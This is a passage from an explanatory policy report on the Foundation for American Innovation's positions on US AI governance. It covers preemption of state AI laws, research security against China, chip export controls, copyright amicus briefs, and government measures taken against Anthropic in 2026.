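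It is also unclear whether Section 6 applies to existing state laws. Under Section 6, states may not "enforce" certain laws, which suggests that it does. But it covers only "new" obligations, and Ball's essay describes a ban on enacting laws. If "new" means passed after the federal law, Colorado could keep its duties for developers too.

Chatbots are harder still, because companies such as OpenAI both build a model and run the service that people use. A state might require a chatbot to direct suicidal users to a crisis line. The company could call this a mental health rule that forces it to retrain its model, and the state could reply that it was regulating only the service. Ball's view supports the company's argument, since he says in his essay that states should not make developers change their systems just to serve local customers. His bill has no exception for children, whereas Trump's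 December 2025 order would leave child safety laws alone.

### A national standard or only a ban?

Someone who supports "preemption" may want federal rules to replace state ones, or may simply want the state rules gone. The main proposals differ on this:

| Proposal | State laws blocked | Duration | Federal rules in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and Rozenshtein, June 2024 | Mainly rules on AI models | Not specified | None required |
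| Moratorium, 2025 | Most laws aimed at AI | Ten years, later five | None |
| Ball's bill, October 2025 | Some rules for developers in four areas | Three years | Disclosure by large developers and makers of children's models |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models | Three years | A frontier safety framework |

Charlie Bullock of LawAI wrote that the moratorium would have nearly eliminated state laws aimed at AI and replaced them with "nothing." According to the notes for FAI's podcast *Trump Calls for Federal AI Standard w/Dean Ball* (Ball and Swarztrauber, 2025), the summer proposal had no federal standards, while supporters of the November one were promising safeguards on AI safety and child protection.

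Ball's bill would preempt state rules for three years in exchange for federal disclosure requirements, which he considers a modest burden. Developers would have to disclose more about catastrophic risks and children, but on pricing and discrimination the bill would block state rules for developers without adding specific federal ones. In those areas it is still close to a ban on state AI rules, though general laws would continue to apply.

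A coalition letter organized by Americans for Prosperity, *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations*, asked Congress on January 28, 2026, to preempt some state laws temporarily while it worked on a national framework. Preemption would then take effect before a national standard existed, possibly long before. Ball's bill would create both at the same time.

### What his colleagues and FAI have said

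Samuel Hammond's position is less clear. He called the White House framework, which asked Congress for preemption, "real progress", but he may have liked other parts of it more. His four requests to the House in September 2025 did not include preemption. It is unclear what he or his colleague Josh Levine thought of the moratorium, the December order or the Great American AI Act.

The clearest support from someone other than Ball is in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Reacting to the AI Action Plan*. Trump's July 2025 plan told agencies to limit some AI funding for states with rules hostile to AI development. One contributor called this "a reasonable incentive" against a patchwork of state laws. The contributor wrote in the first person, so this was a personal view. Supporting the funding limits is also milder than supporting a moratorium, since a state could keep its law if it gave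 up the money.

FAI did not sign the January 2026 letter, although people from the R Street Institute, the Abundance Institute and the Competitive Enterprise Institute did. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* also does not quote FAI among the moratorium's supporters. FAI generally avoids institutional positions, so its absence from both documents doesn't show that it opposed either proposal.

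Dan Lips was no longer head of policy when the Senate voted or Ball wrote his bill, and his work on Congress and GAO doesn't make clear what he thinks about preemption.

### Are states filling a gap?

Critics of preemption argue that states have acted because Congress hasn't. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* reports their concern that the moratorium would remove "some of the only guardrails currently in place." The paper discusses Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which requires companies to get consent before collecting data such as face scans. The law led to a $650 million settlement with Facebook.

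Some conservatives agree, including Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, who wrote that states must stay free to act if there is no comprehensive federal framework. But Cochrane would accept narrow limits on bills like California's and Colorado's.

Ball replies that the gap is smaller than it looks. Courts already apply ordinary liability law to AI, and his bill would keep general privacy and consumer laws. The Illinois law would probably survive because it covers anyone who collects biometric data, not just AI developers. His answer is good where an existing law fits the harm, but weaker where the state wants to require a precaution before anyone is hurt, such as a bias test during training.

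Supporters of preemption also say that startups can't afford to follow dozens of different state laws. That is a fair concern about broad laws like Colorado's, but not about SB 1047, which covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train.

Another objection is that broad preemption is premature. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged it probably unnecessary for now. Bullock has argued that preemption works best when people broadly agree on how to regulate something. Ball concedes that no such agreement exists for AI, and in Hyperdimensional he calls AI preemption "a conceptually mangled thing."

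Ball draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty, arguing that if nobody knows which rules are right, states shouldn't write them either, and that a three-year pause gives the country time to think. He and Rozenshtein had warned in 2024 that even a few years under bad rules could have lasting effects, because companies make AI investments years in advance. But three years without rules could have lasting effects too, especially if a rule would have prevented a serious accident. States can also learn from one another's mistakes, as Ball and Rozenshtein accepted for laws on the use of AI.

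Adding federal standards doesn't end the dispute, as the Great American AI Act draft illustrates. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good unless Congress changed it. Ball's preemption clause is narrower, so it should be easier to defend against this objection, but his federal safety rules would require little more than publication.

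## How do national security arguments enter FAI's work on AI?

Dan Lips has cited national security in calling for closer checks on who receives federal research money. Samuel Hammond and several colleagues cite it in calling for tighter federal export controls on AI chips. In 2026 FAI's lawyers also addressed what the government may do to an American AI company on national security grounds.

### Lips on federally funded research

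Lips made his best-known argument about AI and China in Fox News' *Why is US funding research to help China win*, published on January 30, 2024, while he was head of policy. House Republicans were investigating how a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had received $30 million in federal research funding. He had moved to China in 2020 and was helping Beijing compete in AI. Lips did not name the scientist, who is Song-Chun Zhu. *Ernst Terminating AI Funding to Our Adversaries*, from the Office of Senator Ernst, lists the Army and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, among Zhu's funders since 2001. Tatlow (2023) had reported the $30 million in Newsweek the previous November, in *How the U.S. Funded China's AI Ambitions*.

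Lips thought the case showed that agencies did not know enough about the people they were paying. The National Science Foundation learned of the scientist's collaboration with the Chinese government only after awarding him money. A Senate subcommittee had reported in 2019 that China had been exploiting federally funded research for 20 years, and Lips wrote that agencies were still struggling to vet applicants five years later. GAO had just found that the databases agencies use for screening lack necessary information. Some records have no physical address or date of birth, which lets applicants conceal their identity.

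He wanted OSTP to lead an effort to share information about foreign ownership, control or influence, as GAO had recommended. He also wanted Congress to require agencies, including the intelligence agencies, to share what they know about foreign threats to research. His model was the law Congress passed after the 2001 attacks on sharing information about terrorism. He wanted colleges to disclose more of the money they receive from abroad and urged the Senate to act on the DETERRENT Act, a disclosure bill that the House had passed in December 2023.

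Lips explained that bill in a late 2024 radio interview with Temin, *Why the U.S. has to get serious about security federally funded research*. Colleges had to report foreign gifts and contracts worth $250,000 or more, and the bill would lower the threshold to $50,000. A disclosure law had existed since the 1980s, but the Department of Education hardly enforced it for decades. Lips also cited a House report from that September, which found that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had funded more than 8,000 papers with co-authors linked to China. He acknowledged that much of this was open research, which anyone can read. The concern is therefore more about American money funding joint work useful to China's military than about stolen secrets.

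Lips's remedies address only part of the UCLA case. A missing date of birth would hardly have made a well-known professor difficult to identify, and the gift rules cover payments to colleges, not a scientist's own work in another country. Better information sharing might have alerted the National Science Foundation before it made its award. But it could not have stopped grants made before there was anything to find, and some of the $30 million dates back two decades.

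Lips was no longer head of policy when he returned to research security, meaning measures to stop foreign governments from exploiting federally funded research, in *Securing American Innovation by Improving Research Security* on July 31, 2025. He wrote the paper with Lars Erik Schönander and Elsa Johnson, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Quarterly Update Q3 2025* (2025). Johnson, a research associate, had investigated Chinese espionage at Stanford University.

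In spring 2026, Lips recommended that the State Department evaluate whether to add a civics-based screening to its vetting of foreign students and exchange visitors, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

The Pentagon has since done some of the checking Lips asked for. In October 2026 it announced that audits of major universities had led to the end of more than 80 research collaborations, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026). The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, praised the result. That count doesn't show how many of the collaborations were helping China's military or what the United States lost by ending them.

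### Universities and the case for openness

The Association of American Universities (AAU) replies that Congress has already passed many rules of this kind. AAU's *Securing University Research Against Foreign Threats* (2025) lists seven years of legislation on faculty disclosures, foreign talent programs, staff training, foreign gifts and security reviews of Pentagon-funded projects. Congress has also set up a center where universities can share information about threats. AAU asks Congress to let these measures take effect.

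Its concern is that new rules will duplicate old ones. Congress told the Pentagon to work with universities on research security in the defense act for fiscal year 2019, then changed that provision in the acts for 2020 and 2024, according to a longer AAU list. A university may have barely adapted to one version when the next arrives.

This objection is stronger against some of Lips's proposals than others. Agencies could share information with one another without asking professors to fill in another form. But lowering the gift threshold to $50,000 would mean more paperwork for colleges, and Lips's own account of the 1980s law suggests enforcement was the bigger problem. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* gives Congress another option, setting common minimum requirements for how agencies assess risk.

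A different objection is that the United States leads in science partly because it is open to foreigners. Gannon et al. (2025), in *Reconsidering Research Security*, accept that the government must deal with theft, but also want it to invest in people and infrastructure. They contrast this with the China Initiative, a Justice Department program from 2018 to 2022 whose focus on theft was controversial.

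Losing talent may be a serious problem for AI. The Carnegie Endowment reported in December 2025 that a larger share of talented Chinese AI researchers appears to be staying in China instead of coming to America, though the data are limited. From 2018 on, visa restrictions and talk of banning Chinese students left many researchers already in America uncertain about their future.

Lips treats Zhu's career as a case of American money helping a rival, but it is also a case of America losing a leading scientist who had spent half his life there. NDTV's *Leading AI Expert Song-Chun Zhu Relocates to China Amid US-China Tech Rivalry* attributes his move to a mix of personal conviction, professional ambition and geopolitics. Closer vetting might have saved some of the grant money, but it would not have made him more likely to stay.

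In the 2024 interview, Temin asked Lips whether anyone properly vetted the loyalties of Chinese researchers in America. Lips said he didn't know, and added that it was valuable for colleges to welcome students from around the world. "Academic exchange is critical," he said. He wanted the public to know who was paying for university programs, particularly those involving national security research.

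That answer treats foreign students mainly as a way to spread American values, whereas his critics are more concerned with the research those students do. Lips's March 2026 paper for FAI, *Winning the Talent Race*, listed in the National Security Institute's *Opinion Pieces*, is about identifying and developing America's future scientists. Having more of them would eventually make the country less dependent on foreign researchers, but it takes well over a decade to turn a promising child into a scientist.

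### Chips, models and China

Training a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced chips, and American companies design most of the best ones. The United States can slow Chinese developers by refusing to sell these chips to China, even if it doesn't know exactly what those developers are building.

Hammond has been FAI's most persistent advocate of these controls. He called for them in 2023 and again before the House in September 2025. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, he wrote in July 2025 that the AI Action Plan reflected recommendations from FAI's team, including stronger controls on AI chips and semiconductor manufacturing. But he also criticized the administration that summer in "Trump's Misguided Chips Deal with China," published in City Journal. He presented the Chip Security Act as a bipartisan answer to smuggling, since a ban on sales does little if middlemen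 in other countries can buy the chips and send them on.

In spring 2026, Hammond and Daniel King called another bill, the MATCH Act, "the missing piece" in America's export control strategy for AI. The Foundation for American Innovation says King also gave technical help on the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. That bill targets unauthorized distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a competitor's model. Chip controls offer limited protection if a Chinese company can copy much of what an American model has learned by asking it enough questions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted unanimously to advance the bill.

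Other fellows have criticized particular companies. In 2025, the blog Astral Codex Ten quoted David Cowan, a non-resident fellow, as saying that "NVIDIA is a national security risk." Luke Hogg, then FAI's director of technology policy, published "Microsoft Aided an Adversary's AI Ambitions" in June 2025, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Luke Hogg* (2025), and later wrote that Oracle was powering China's surveillance state.

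FAI shows little sign of internal dispute over whether to restrict chip sales to China. In early 2026 it also published "An Allied World on the American AI Stack," a paper by four outside researchers that proposed promoting AI exports to treaty allies and important undecided countries. The researchers wanted American technology and standards to take hold there before good alternatives appeared, according to FAI.

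People who want to sell chips to China similarly argue that Chinese developers will otherwise build or buy an alternative. The best reply is that an ally's dependence on American chips does the United States little harm, while a rival could use the same chips for military purposes. That reply is convincing for the most advanced chips, but less so for older ones that China can nearly match.

A person can consistently support strict export controls and oppose heavy rules at home. Someone whose main fear is that China will get the most powerful AI first has good reason to want a ban on chip sales, because it slows Chinese developers without restricting how American developers build AI, though it costs American chipmakers revenue. The same person has good reason to oppose a licensing system for AI models, because it would slow American developers.

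The combination is harder to defend if you think AI is dangerous in anyone's hands. A model that could help a terrorist make a biological weapon is a threat even if an American company built it. Hammond takes account of this. The FAI recommendations he saw in the Action Plan included stronger oversight of frontier AI companies to avoid worst-case scenarios.

### Whom does the race framing help?

Critics of the phrase "AI race" say it serves AI companies, because a company can describe almost any rule or lawsuit that costs it money as a gift to China. For example, in 2025 Tim Hwang filed an amicus brief (a submission from someone who is not a party to the case) in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright dispute over works used to train Anthropic's models. He asked the Ninth Circuit to pause the certification of a class of rightsholders. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, he warned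 that a class action could be a "death knell" for the company and could harm AI investment, open-source AI and the national security community's use of AI.

The Justice Department went further on September 1, 2026, when it filed a statement backing OpenAI in another copyright case and warned that restrictions on AI training threaten national security, according to Revera's *US DOJ Backs OpenAI in Copyright Case*.

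These warnings may be accurate, but they have very little bearing on whether a company had the right to copy an author's book. By the same reasoning, AI companies could ask for free chips. Congress could pay the authors if it thinks the country needs cheap training data for its security.

The criticism applies less well to FAI's work on China. Chip controls cost Nvidia sales, and Hogg's articles presumably displeased Microsoft and Oracle. Still, companies that build frontier models have less to lose from controls that hold back their Chinese competitors, and some of them sponsor FAI's gala. Lips wrote of an "AI arms race" in 2024, but his proposals would have imposed duties on agencies and colleges and given AI companies nothing.

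In "The Race Worth Winning," published in early 2026, Dean Ball and the Carnegie Endowment's Anton Leicht argued that the countries with the most to gain or lose from AI are middle powers, which have strong industries and institutions but can't build frontier models themselves.

### Security powers against American companies

Early in 2026 the Department of War moved to exclude Anthropic from federal contracts on national security grounds. Hwang and research fellow Sam Roland filed an amicus brief supporting Anthropic's emergency request for a stay. According to FAI, they argued that the government must give every American company the fair process Congress has laid down before shutting it out. This procedural argument would let the government exclude a company that was a real threat, provided it followed that process. Zach Graves and Max Bodach, FAI's executive vice president, made a broader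 objection in "Blacklisting Anthropic Weakens U.S. AI Leadership," citing national strength as a reason to oppose a national security measure.

On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to Lawfare. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion article, called export-control authority "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had. Some experts doubt that this authority fits AI models at all, since lawmakers designed it for goods that leave the country, not software that people use remotely. But the article said officials probably saw a real threat. If they did, a slow process could have been dangerous.

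Ball's complaint that month about unknown requirements in the government's testing program also applies to this order. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* similarly objects that the executive branch is choosing which models companies can release, without legal authority and under rules it has mostly kept secret.

People at FAI can support chip controls without supporting the June order. A chip rule can specify in advance, for every seller, which chips it may not ship and where, whereas the order stopped one company from offering particular models. Even so, people who ask the government to use export controls aggressively against China should expect officials to find other uses for them. Blaine Dillingham has raised a related concern about state power, presenting a surveillance reform bill as a way to avoid concentrating power through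 AI.

FAI launched its own legal program, Frontier Legal Defense, on June 29, while Anthropic's models were still unavailable. The foundation's *FAI Launches Frontier Legal Defense Program* (2026) does not mention the order, but it lists "battles around government control and lab autonomy" among the disputes that courts will have to settle. Hwang, who leads the program, was previously general counsel of Inflection AI, an AI developer, and worked on AI policy at Google.

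FAI describes the program as a rapid-response legal team that will oppose the concentration of power, "incumbent rent-seeking" and government overreach in AI. Rent-seeking means using law or politics to extract money without producing anything more. The program uses legal advocacy, public interest litigation and education, and aims to train lawyers who understand where the technology is going. Hwang said AI's builders had neglected the courts "at their peril."

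The program's aims could conflict. A lawsuit that protects a leading AI company from the government may protect one that is accumulating too much power. FAI's second-quarter update says the program will defend AI from government overreach "while preserving alignment with the national interest," but doesn't explain who defines that interest when the government and a company disagree.

The program's work included an amicus brief, dated October 30, in the OpenAI copyright litigation, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Tim Hwang* (2026). Hwang's earlier copyright briefs favored AI developers. *Brief for Amicus Curae Foundation for American Innovation in Support of Defendant-Appellant* (Hwang, 2025) supported Ross Intelligence, an AI company that Thomson Reuters had sued. Hwang filed that brief in FAI's own name, which is unusual because FAI generally leaves positions to its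 staff.

If the October brief also favored the developer, Frontier Legal Defense was on the same side as the Justice Department. That would fit its stated aims if it sees the copyright owners as the rent-seeking incumbents. The program would show more independence if it took a case against a frontier AI company, which its aim of fighting concentrated power would allow.
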